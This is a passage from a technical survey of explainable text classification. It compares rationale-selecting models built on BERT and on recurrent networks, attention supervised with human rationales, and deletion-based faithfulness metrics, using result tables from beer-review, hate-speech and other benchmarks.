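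The main obstacle is memory, because training normally stores the intermediate results for every excerpt. But the maximum score depends only on the highest-scoring excerpt. If three excerpts score 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7, a slight change to the first or third leaves the maximum at 1.5, so their gradients are zero. MIL-BERT therefore processes all the excerpts once without storing anything for gradients, then reruns only the highest-scoring excerpt for each class with gradients. A tweet collection of average length, 77,000 tokens, gives about 1,200 excerpts, but an eight-class model needs to store intermediate results for at most eight of them. Training time still grows with length, and one step on a million tokens took close to 100 seconds.

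This design also narrows the gap in the usual guarantee. The score that selects an excerpt also decides the prediction, and it depends only on that excerpt's text, so no selector that has read the whole document can signal the label through its choice of excerpt. But the rationale is coarse because it consists of whole excerpts. To find the important words within an excerpt, Cadigan and colleagues use a form of Integrated Gradients, which brings back the problems of post hoc scores.

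On a benchmark for long documents, MIL-BERT scored highest on only one of four datasets. The first two rows give accuracy and the last two give F1. "BERT + random" is BERT with some extra text chosen at random.

| Dataset | MIL-BERT | BERT | BERT + random | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan | 92.31 | 92.00 | 89.23 | 95.69 |
| 20News | 85.25 | 84.79 | 84.65 | 83.39 |
| EURLEX | 69.21 | 73.09 | 73.22 | 54.53 |
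| Book summaries | 58.16 | 58.18 | 59.36 | 56.53 |

The result on Hyperpartisan, a test for one-sided news, varied by 5.2 points between runs, so the gap to Longformer is uncertain. On EURLEX, which has 4,271 classes of European legislation, the model needs an excerpt for each class, which limited the excerpts to 64 tokens. The benchmark is also a weak test of long input, because half the texts have at most 544 tokens in two of the datasets and at most 357 in the other two.

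MIL-BERT did better on truly long inputs where one passage can be enough to determine the answer. It beat the previous best results at identifying trigger warnings in stories (F1 of 0.37 against 0.352) and the political bias of news sources (an average error of 0.22 against 0.32). It was better at predicting celebrities' gender (0.783 against 0.726) and occupation (0.549 against 0.515) from their tweets, but worse at predicting their age (0.571 against 0.618) and fame (0.43 against 0.551). Cadigan and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "my husband" can reveal gender, whereas the evidence for age and fame is spread over many tweets. A model that predicts from a few excerpts cannot combine that many weak clues, and a short rationale could not show them all.

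## Why have BERT selectors often chosen worse rationales than small recurrent networks?

On beer reviews, the usual test for models whose selector and predictor train together, select-then-predict models have often produced worse rationales with BERT than with a small recurrent network, even though BERT's pre-training should help. Yuan, Hu and colleagues compared the two on comments about smell in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. The rationales of a Lei-style model had a token F1 of 41.8 out of 100 with a one-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT. For FR (folded rationalization), in which the selector and predictor share one encoder, F1 fell from 50.2 to 39.5.

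*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger gap. The table shows their results for comments on appearance, from a subset of beer reviews chosen by Lei and colleagues to weaken the correlation between a beer's ratings. ELECTRA is another pre-trained Transformer, used here in its small version, and MCD is the group's own method.

| Method | GRU | ELECTRA | BERT |
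|---|---|---|---|
| Lei-style model | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| FR | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| MCD | 80.1 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

People marked 18.5 per cent of the words in these reviews, and the models selected a similar share, so random selection would give an F1 of about 18.5. The Lei-style model did slightly worse than that with BERT. The same group ran the model again for *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and got an F1 of 20.5.

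*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) used BERT in two other designs. One was the information bottleneck of Paranjape and colleagues. The other was SPECTRA, which finds the highest-scoring set of words within a fixed limit, without random sampling. Liu and colleagues quote the two models' F1 on appearance as 20.5 and 28.6. These models kept only 10 per cent of the text, while the annotated rationales cover 18.5 per cent. The limit explains only part of the low scores, because a perfect selection of that size would still have scored about 70 out of 100 (2 × 10/(10 + 18.5) = 0.70).

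### How a selector and predictor can agree on a code

In ordinary training, the selector can learn to pick meaningless words that signal the label to the predictor, a failure called degenerate selection.

1. At first, the selector chooses almost at random. By chance, it keeps a comma in 60 per cent of the positive reviews and 40 per cent of the negative ones, where it more often keeps "the".
2. The predictor learns to treat a comma as a sign of a positive review, which is right 60 per cent of the time.
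3. The selector can now lower the loss by keeping commas in positive reviews and "the" in negative ones. It reads the whole text, so it can learn to tell them apart.
4. The predictor becomes more accurate and relies on the code more. Switching to "superb" would now raise the loss at first, because the predictor has not learned what that word means.

*FR* reports a negative review of a beer's smell in which people marked "stale cereal grains dominate" as the rationale. A Lei-style model selected a single hyphen instead and still predicted the right label.

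Recurrent networks have this problem too. To test how easily training settles on a code, the FR paper first trained a GRU selector to keep the first word of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones, then trained the full Lei-style model as usual on comments about palate. The final F1 was 65.5 without this pretraining, 43.9 when the selector's initial code matched the label in about 63 per cent of reviews, and 8.8 when it matched in about 76 per cent.

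Liu and colleagues found signs of such a code without deliberately introducing one. In a Lei-style GRU model for hotel cleanliness, the predictor classified reviews well from the selected words but labelled every review negative when given the full text.

### Are BERT's final vectors too similar?

Yuan and colleagues argue that BERT makes the problem worse because the hidden vectors of different tokens become alike in its last layer, which makes it hard for a selector to tell "superb" from "the". They measure the spread of the vectors with the trace of their covariance matrix. This is the sum, over the 768 dimensions, of the variance across tokens. If *h<sub>k</sub>* is the vector at position *k* and *h̄* is the average vector, it equals

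$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert h_k-\bar h\rVert^2$$

On hotel reviews, the trace was much smaller after the last layer than after the other layers in the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

A selector may still be able to separate the tokens when the trace is small. Suppose "superb" has the vector (1, 0) and "the" has (0, 1), which gives a trace of 1. Dividing both vectors by 10 lowers the trace to 0.01, but a selector with weights ten times as large would give the same scores. The recovery test by Brunner and colleagues also suggests that the tokens of a text remain distinguishable in BERT's last layer.

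The second part of the explanation is that aspects are correlated. A beer that tastes good usually smells good, so comments on taste help to predict the smell rating. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a beer from a good brand has a 90 per cent chance of tasting good and a 90 per cent chance of smelling good, both chances are 10 per cent for a bad brand, and the smell rating matches the actual smell 90 per cent of the time. If half the brands are good, a beer that tastes good also smells good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and gets a positive smell rating with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.76. A selector that picks comments on taste can therefore predict the smell rating fairly well, and training can get stuck at that choice.

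To test whether spurious correlations affect BERT more, Yuan and colleagues trained BERT and GRU classifiers to predict appearance ratings equally well. BERT then predicted the smell and palate ratings better, which they interpret as a stronger effect of spurious correlations. But BERT may instead have learned more general signs of praise and criticism. In their example, the beer looks good but smells and tastes bad, and the BERT classifier gets all three aspects right, while the GRU classifier calls all three positive. Learning general signs of sentiment could still help a predictor use comments on the wrong aspect, but it is different from confusing the aspects.

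Yuan and colleagues also counted the reviews that the Lei-style BERT model classified correctly with a poor rationale, meaning one that contained less than a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30 per cent punctuation or function words, such as articles and prepositions. These made up 47.7 per cent of test reviews, and the rates were clearly lower with a GRU. The 30 per cent threshold is low, since half the words in "a hint of the grapefruit flavor" are function words. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the figure for BERT fell to 12.4 per cent. Many of the poor rationales may therefore have been ordinary phrases about the wrong aspect rather than meaningless codes.

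Neither part of this explanation fits all the results. BERT failed on the subset with weaker correlations between aspects, where comments on the wrong aspect should help less. MCD worked well with BERT even though its selector is an ordinary encoder with a linear layer on top, so BERT's final vectors can support good selections. FR with ELECTRA reached an F1 of 56.7 on smell but only 18.0 on appearance and 11.3 on palate. If similar vectors were the main problem, we would expect ELECTRA to do badly on all three.

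### Is the predictor too good at using hints?

*FR* attributes more of the problem to how the selector and predictor train together. It reports that a Lei-style predictor learns faster than the selector, and so adapts to bad selections before the selector has improved. With GRUs, the rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. The FR method shares one encoder between the two parts so that they learn at the same speed. This helped with GRUs, but FR's F1 of 29.8 with BERT suggests that matching the speeds is not enough for a large pre-trained model.

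Liu and colleagues suggest that BERT can recognise very small oddities in a selection. A BERT predictor could therefore learn a code from a weaker pattern than a GRU would need. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't measure how weak a pattern BERT can learn.

DAR adds a second predictor, which the group trains on full texts and then freezes. If *Z* is the selected text, *y* the correct label and pred<sup>t</sup> the frozen predictor, training minimises

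$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathrm{pred}(Z),y\bigr)+\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathrm{pred}^{t}(Z),y\bigr)+\Omega(M)$$

where Ω(*M*) penalises the wrong length and broken spans. The frozen predictor has never received a rationale, so it cannot learn that a comma means "positive". The selector has to find words that would also count as evidence in a full review. On appearance, DAR with BERT had an F1 of 72.8, compared with 20.5 for the Lei-style model. With GRUs, DAR reached 79.8, so it repaired most of the damage without making BERT the better choice.

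MCD stands for minimum conditional dependence. It trains one predictor on both the full text *X* and the selected text, and trains the selector to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{pred}(X)\,\|\,\mathrm{pred}(Z)\bigr)+\Omega(M)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two predicted distributions. The reasoning is that if *Z* contains every part of the text that directly causes the label, the rest adds no information about the label. A perfect code could also satisfy this objective, because the predictor would give the same answer from the code as from the full text. Training on full texts seems to make such a code less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

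The group tested all three methods with the planted first-word code, again with GRUs on comments about palate. The table gives the final F1 for each target accuracy of the code, though the actual starting accuracies were up to about 3 points higher than the targets.

| Target accuracy of the code | Lei-style | FR | DAR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| 70% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 51.2 | 61.4 |
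| 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 63.1 |

MCD was hardly affected by the code and was the only one of the four methods that improved when BERT replaced the GRU. This supports the view that BERT's failures are largely a training problem, although one method on one aspect of beer reviews is limited evidence.

Researchers may simply not have found the right settings for BERT. Liu and colleagues say their results with pre-trained models are very sensitive to tuning, and they cite a paper by Zhang and colleagues in which tiny changes to the settings made large differences. They call the obstacles "mysterious" and, until someone explains them, recommend testing new methods on small models.

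### PLMR

Yuan and colleagues designed PLMR to address both the similar vectors and the overly accommodating predictor. It splits one pre-trained model into a selector and a predictor. In BERT-base, it works as follows:

1. The first five layers process the full text.
2. Layers 6 and 7 each drop some tokens. A small linear layer decides which tokens to keep, using Gumbel-softmax, and PLMR multiplies the dropped tokens' vectors by zero. A token dropped in layer 6 cannot return in layer 7.
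3. The tokens that remain after layer 7 are the rationale. The target share falls in equal steps, so for a final rationale of 10 per cent, layer 6 would keep 55 per cent.
4. The last five layers process the result, average the vectors and predict the label.
5. During training only, the last five layers also predict the label from the full text.

If 𝓛<sub>r</sub> is the loss from the rationale and 𝓛<sub>x</sub> the loss from the full text, the whole objective is

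$$\mathcal{L}_r+\mathcal{L}_x+\lambda\,h(\mathcal{L}_r-\mathcal{L}_x)+\Omega$$

where *h* is an increasing function and Ω again controls length and continuity. The third term is meant to make the rationale at least as useful as the full text. Yuan and colleagues use λ = 1 and give *h*(*x*) = *x* as one possible choice. With that choice, the first three terms add up to 2𝓛<sub>r</sub>, so the full-text loss cancels out. The full text can therefore guide training only if *h* has another form or the code blocks some of the gradients.

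The table gives F1 scores for rationales that contain about 10 per cent of the text. CR is the causal method of Zhang and colleagues. The first five rows use only reviews of up to 120 tokens, and the last four include longer ones.

| Reviews and method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Lei-style with BERT | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Short, FR with BERT | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
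| Short, CR with BERT | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| Short, PLMR without full-text losses | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Short, PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| Longer, Lei-style with GRU | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Longer, FR with GRU | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| Longer, MCD with GRU | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Longer, PLMR | 70.0 | 69.2 | 56.6 |

PLMR did best in both groups and kept most of its lead without the full-text losses. On hotel service, its lead over MCD with a GRU was much smaller, 49.2 to 47.8. Larger models brought no clear benefit. With 20 per cent of the text selected, F1 on appearance was 89.0 for BERT-base and 88.3 for BERT-large.

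The selections were best when the selector had seven of BERT-base's twelve layers and became worse with more or fewer. Yuan and colleagues think more layers hurt because the vectors become similar, and fewer hurt because the predictor then has too many layers and overfits bad selections. Changing the split alters both the selector and the predictor, so this experiment can't show which explanation matters more. Using two pruning layers instead of one clearly helped BERT-base, and BERT-large did best with three.

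### How reliable is the comparison?

The appearance and palate scores in the table above don't show whether BERT or a GRU works better in the Lei-style model. F1 is higher with BERT on both appearance (25.2 against 23.6) and palate (29.7 against 24.0), but the BERT figures come from the paper on CR and the GRU figures from earlier work that used longer reviews. The comparison on smell is fairer because Yuan and colleagues retrained the GRU models on the short reviews, and there BERT was worse. However, different groups tuned the two models.

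The choice of reviews greatly affects F1. PLMR's F1 on appearance is 56.8 in one comparison and 70.0 in the other, probably because only the first leaves out reviews over 120 tokens. This 13.2-point difference is larger than the 9.8-point gap between the Lei-style GRU and BERT models on smell. But it is much smaller than the gap of nearly 58 points on the less correlated subset, so differences between datasets probably don't explain all of BERT's disadvantage.

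The annotated beer reviews are also unbalanced. For appearance, 923 are positive and 13 are negative, so the F1 values almost entirely reflect performance on positive reviews. The imbalance makes accuracy hard to interpret too. The Lei-style BERT model with an F1 of 20.5 was 92.1 per cent accurate, but always answering "positive" would be 98.6 per cent accurate, so the model's accuracy is not good evidence of a code.

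PLMR may also lack the main advantage of a select-then-predict model, which is that the predictor uses only the rationale. Yuan and colleagues write that PLMR's predictor does this, but their equations apply the mask to hidden vectors in layers 6 and 7, so information from dropped words can still reach the predictor. PLMR's rationales agree well with human ones, but if the code follows these equations, they don't show which words the predictor used. A direct test would be to run only the selected words through all twelve layers and see whether the predictions stay the same.

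### Misleading sentences

In most direct comparisons, BERT and GRU selectors pick individual words from beer and hotel reviews. Chen and colleagues also tested BERT models that select whole sentences to check facts (FEVER) and answer questions (MultiRC and SQuAD). They tested no GRU models, so their results show how BERT selectors perform on other tasks but not which network is better.

They added a misleading sentence to each test text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review, and measured how much performance fell. A good selector should leave this sentence out of the rationale. The table gives accuracy before and after the addition, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1 for the answer.

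| Dataset | Full-text BERT | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The models with selectors had smaller drops in performance than the full-text model on four of the five datasets. However, some of them performed worse to begin with, and on SQuAD the full-text model was still the best after the change.

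The beer result is surprising, because the rationales of these two models agreed poorly with human ones. It also counts against the idea that their selectors classified the review themselves and signalled the answer through their choice of rationale. Such a selector would read the added sentence too, so we would expect it to be misled about as often as the full-text classifier. But the information bottleneck model lost only 5.8 points, compared with 34.3 for the full-text classifier.

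On hotel reviews, both models' performance fell more than the full-text classifier's. Chen and colleagues traced this to the words the models selected. When they added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to the hotel reviews, the information bottleneck model included the adjective in its rationale 98.5 per cent of the time. In the beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the added sentence only 20.5 per cent of the time.

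Training the selector on human rationales as well made the bottleneck model more vulnerable. Its accuracy loss on FEVER grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points. When the misleading sentence came first, the model selected it in 88 per cent of texts, compared with 56 per cent without human rationales. Chen and colleagues got better results from a simpler kind of supervision, in which they inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and taught the selector to reject them. The model without human rationales then selected the misleading sentence in 9 per cent of texts, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

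## Does training on human rationales make attention a better explanation?

Human rationales can be used to train attention-based explanations as well as selectors. One approach fine-tunes BERT as a classifier with an added loss that pulls its attention towards the words people marked. Another leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network to predict, from BERT's attention weights, which words people would mark.

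### Pulling attention towards the marked words

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) found that human judges preferred explanations from attention trained on human rationales to those from ordinary attention. Their preference measures plausibility, since the judges could not know what the model relied on.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to hate speech. Its dataset has about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal, and three annotators per post marked the words behind their label. Mathew and colleagues average the marks and apply softmax to get a target *t* that sums to 1. They then add the cross-entropy −Σ *t<sub>i</sub>* log *a<sub>i</sub>* to the classification loss, where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the attention weight from [CLS] to token *i*.

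*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, which Eilertsen and colleagues published in November 2025, uses a squared error instead. Their method, SRA, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if at least half the annotators marked the token and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts with marked words. SRA supervises a single attention head, in BERT's ninth layer.

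The weights *a<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1, so the second term is lowest when the marked words share the attention equally. In the eleven-position film review, with "acting is superb" marked, putting a third of the attention on each marked word gives 3 × (2/3)²/11 ≈ 0.12, while putting all of it on "superb" gives 2/11 ≈ 0.18. Training with this loss therefore encourages attention to "is" even if "superb" alone is enough for the classification.

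The table shows results on the HateXplain test posts, using attention as the explanation. Lower is better for sufficiency only.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent, HateXplain loss | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
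| BERT, HateXplain loss | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, SRA | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The HateXplain loss made the recurrent network's attention more plausible but BERT's less plausible, and it is unclear why. SRA raised BERT's token F1 by 0.154 with almost no change in accuracy. AUPRC, which needs no cut-off, fell slightly, so some of the F1 gain may come from how many words SRA selects rather than how it ranks them.

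The evidence that SRA's explanations are more faithful, as Eilertsen and colleagues describe them, is mixed at best. Sufficiency improved, but comprehensiveness fell by 0.030, more than the standard deviation of 0.019 across SRA's runs.

SRA also looks less faithful than post hoc methods on Portuguese Instagram comments. With a Portuguese BERT, its comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP, although its token F1 was higher, at 0.745 compared with 0.670 for LIME and 0.683 for SHAP. The comparison is rough because the LIME and SHAP figures come from an earlier paper that tested a sample of the offensive comments.

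The attention was suspiciously easy to redirect. Without supervision, the chosen head had a token F1 of 0.122 on HateXplain. Setting α to just 0.05 raised this to 0.540, and α = 100 raised it to 0.678, while the classifier's own F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. Any of the layer's twelve heads worked about equally well. BERT has 143 other heads, so the classifier may not need the supervised one for its predictions.

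### Learning to read a frozen BERT's attention

Mihaila takes the second approach in ExpNet (January 2026). For each token, ExpNet uses two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from [CLS] to the token and one from the token to [CLS]. These 24 weights pass through a hidden layer of 16 units to a single output, the probability that a person would mark the token. ExpNet has only 417 parameters.

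Most tokens are unmarked and easy to classify, so ExpNet trains with a focal loss, which gives easy tokens less influence. If *p* is the probability ExpNet assigns to a token's correct label, the loss is proportional to −(1 − *p*)² log *p*. The factor in front of the logarithm is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.9. ExpNet keeps every token with an output above 0.5, or the highest-scoring token if there are none.

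Mihaila used three tasks, sentiment (SST-2), ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain), training ExpNet on two at a time and testing it on the third. The table gives token F1. The best untrained method on SST-2 was a product of attention and gradients. On CoLA and HateXplain it was Grad-CAM, which weights the final hidden vectors by their gradients.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
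|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best untrained method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet did best on all three tasks, but it could choose how many words to mark, while the untrained methods had to mark a fixed number. On CoLA, this usually meant marking the whole sentence, and all the untrained methods did worse than random marking. On SST-2, ExpNet's precision of 0.285 and recall of 0.660 imply that it marked about 2.3 times as many words as the annotators. On AUROC, which measures only how the words are ranked, ExpNet did best on SST-2, but some gradient methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

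Mihaila also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mark the SST-2 and CoLA training sentences. The paper says that two people independently annotated the test sentences, but its appendix describes them as verifying Claude's rationales for only some of them. If the appendix is right, the SST-2 and CoLA scores partly measure agreement with Claude. HateXplain is the cleanest test, because people marked its posts and ExpNet had trained only on the other two tasks.

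ExpNet is trained and tested only on texts that BERT classified correctly, so its scores don't show how useful it would be for finding the cause of an error. Mihaila argues that deletion tests are unreliable and measures only agreement with the annotations, so there is no direct evidence of faithfulness.

### When do human rationales help the classifier?

A classifier that learned to use the marked evidence might also become more accurate. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) first checked whether the marked words are useful to BERT by giving an ordinary fine-tuned BERT only those words. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 73.9 per cent on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2 to 89.4 on FEVER and from 89.7 to 73.9 on e-SNLI.

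On MultiRC, the rationales lost their advantage over the full text once Carton and colleagues had removed about 40 per cent of the marked words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Some rationales were misleading: BERT gave the wrong answer from 26 per cent of them, and in about a quarter of those cases it had been right with the full text.

They then trained BERT select-then-predict models on the human rationales. Standard supervision, which treats every token equally, gave accuracies of 67.0, 90.7 and 87.8 per cent on MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI, and beat ordinary BERT only on FEVER. The best variants reached 71.2, 91.5 and 90.1 per cent. The gains were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. These scores are probably slightly inflated because they come from the best of 72 models per dataset (36 for e-SNLI).

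The best variants for MultiRC and e-SNLI penalised missed words more heavily. All three best variants also labelled the unselected words as unimportant instead of hiding them. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor can still use those words, so the rationale no longer limits what the predictor relies on.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested attention supervision more broadly. They added a loss on the last layer's attention while fine-tuning BERT, ModernBERT and two small decoders (Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 versions of six tasks. Average F1 improved on six versions for BERT and seven for Pythia. The improvement was consistent across three runs in 83 per cent of these cases for BERT but only 43 per cent for Pythia.

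The clearest difference was in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data. Supervision raised BERT's F1 by 14 per cent, from 0.692 to about 0.79, and lowered Pythia's by 7 per cent, from 0.712 to about 0.66. Pythia's drop varied too much between runs to be reliable. On familiar topics, its F1 also fell by 7 per cent, but more consistently, while BERT's rose by 1 per cent. One possible reason for Pythia's decline is that its positions can attend only to earlier tokens, which makes some attention targets impossible to reach.

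On HateXplain, training on every word that at least one annotator marked helped BERT, Pythia and ModernBERT more than training on only the words that all annotators marked. This fits Carton and colleagues' finding that words missing from a rationale matter more than extra ones.

Kamp and colleagues also found that low sufficiency, meaning that the marked words alone predict the label well, did not identify the texts where supervision would help, contrary to their expectation. In the tasks they examined, models mostly classified the texts with the highest sufficiency correctly. This follows partly from the formula, which measures sufficiency for the correct label. A value above 0.5 requires that label to have a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which makes the prediction correct.

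### Does the classifier rely on the marked words?

Attention supervision could improve plausibility without improving faithfulness. Pruthi and colleagues trained attention away from gender words while the model went on using them. Similar training could direct attention towards "superb" while the model continues to rely on "but", because information from "but" can reach the vector at "superb" in earlier layers. UNIREX has a separate loss for faithfulness, but the SRA and HateXplain losses reward only agreement with human rationales.

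Attention weights are part of the classifier, so training them changes the classifier too. A model trained to attend to the words annotators marked might therefore really use those words. Eilertsen and colleagues give an example that seems to fit, a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes. With SRA, attention moved to the marked words, and the probability of the correct label, hate speech, rose from 7 to 39 per cent. This could be chance, though, since two training runs can differ on a single post.

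Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested the reply directly. They trained a RoBERTa-based classifier on film-review sentences while using rationales to supervise one kind of token score, then checked whether the classifier's other token scores also moved towards those rationales. A fixed rule had derived the rationales from people's sentiment ratings of phrases.

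The table gives each score's AUC, the percentage chance that a marked token ranks above an unmarked one. Random scores would get 50. In the "enforced" rows, training had to keep the disagreement with the marks below a fixed limit. The last column gives the classifier's F1.

| Supervision | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
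| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Attention, enforced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 |
| Rollout, enforced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |

Supervising attention more than doubled attention's own AUC but barely changed the AUC of the other explanation methods, apart from a modest rise for ALTI. Even enforcing the supervision left DecompX, the method that covers the most of the network, slightly below its starting point. Ferreira and colleagues also found that only the top layer's attention had become more plausible. They conclude that the classifier can still use words outside the human rationales in its lower layers without this showing in the top layer's attention.

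The reply is more convincing when the supervised score covers the whole network. Enforcing agreement for rollout raised every other score, so the classifier trained this way probably did rely more on the marked words. But its F1 fell by 3.3 points, and it did worse than the unsupervised classifier on reviews from other sources, where ordinary attention supervision did slightly better. So greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to explain why attention supervision helps with unfamiliar data.

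Two other results support this conclusion. Kamp and colleagues found that attention supervision did not move sufficiency for the marked words closer to zero in either BERT or Pythia. If the models had come to depend on those words, we would expect their predictions from the words alone to be closer to their predictions from the full text. *REFER* (2023), which trains a rationale extractor and a classifier together, reached about the same plausibility with half the human annotations as with all of them, but its faithfulness did not clearly vary with the number of annotations.

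Some evidence supports the reply. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, retrained SRA with different ways of combining the annotators' marks. On the Portuguese comments, versions with higher token F1 also had higher comprehensiveness. The worst version had a token F1 of 0.322 and a comprehensiveness of 0.142, while the best had 0.745 and 0.454. On HateXplain, however, the version with the highest token F1 (0.681) had lower comprehensiveness than two others. Each version was trained only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

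The reply doesn't apply to ExpNet, because BERT stays frozen. Half of ExpNet's inputs also cannot have affected the prediction, because they are last-layer attention weights from a word to [CLS]. These weights change only that word's final vector, which the classifier never uses. Yet on HateXplain, a version of ExpNet with only these weights, twelve per token, had a token F1 of 0.503, higher than the full network's 0.473. The weights may still reflect earlier computations that did affect the prediction, but a network can learn to predict what people would mark from attention that played no part in the classifier's decision.

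## How far can tests of faithfulness be trusted on a Transformer?

Most of the evidence on faithfulness so far comes from comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both assume that a model becomes less confident without the words it relied on. But it can also become less confident because the remaining text is strange, and it can stay confident without a word it used if another word supports the same prediction.

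### Unfamiliar text

When removing "acting" and "superb" from the film review lowers the probability of "positive", part of the drop may come from the broken grammar of the remaining text. Lyu and colleagues warn that a nonsensical input can lower a model's confidence even if the removed words were unimportant.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when deleting words changes a single trained model's output, the deletion is clearly the cause. But training on ordinary reviews doesn't teach a model how to respond to fragments, so the new output depends heavily on the model's random starting weights and on settings that its developer chose. People expect a rationale to reflect what the model learned from data, not these other factors.

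Their example is a BERT classifier that labels single words, tested by replacing the word with [MASK]. Suppose (the numbers are invented) two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Because fine-tuning never included [MASK], one run might give [MASK] a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "superb" would then be 0.45 in one run and 0.05 in the other, although both runs learned the same thing about the word.

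As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose adding incomplete texts to the training data. For each text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, but it changed the deletion scores much more. Random search, one of the methods they tested, tries many random rationales for a text and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness fell from 0.56 with ordinary BERT classifiers to 0.32 with those trained on incomplete texts. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, its sufficiency worsened from −0.02 to 0.15. Hase and colleagues think that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a fragment that happens to push the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

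The ranking of methods also changed. By sufficiency on SNLI, LIME ranked seventh of eight with the ordinary classifiers and fourth with the retrained ones. By comprehensiveness, only two neighbouring methods swapped places.

Retraining produces a different model, whose rationales don't explain the original one, and the accuracy figures don't show this problem. The extra training texts may also change what the model relies on. For example, if a review keeps its positive label after "acting" and "superb" are removed, the model could learn to treat "but" as praise.

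### Different models, different scales

Deletion scores also depend on what a model predicts for an empty text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a harmless Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one". Annotators had to mark personal attacks and found none, so the rationale was empty. The model predicts "no attack" for an empty text anyway, so this rationale counted as almost perfectly sufficient.

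They correct for this by dividing by the difference between the probability on the full text, *p*(*x*), and the probability of the same class on an empty text, *p*(∅). When the probabilities lie between these two values, the corrected scores are

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}=\frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus r)}{p(x)-p(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{normalised sufficiency}=\frac{p(r)-p(\varnothing)}{p(x)-p(\varnothing)}$$

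Higher is better for both. The table applies them to the film review, with "acting" and "superb" as the rationale. Classifier A is the one from the earlier example, and classifier B leans towards "positive" whatever the input. The numbers are invented.

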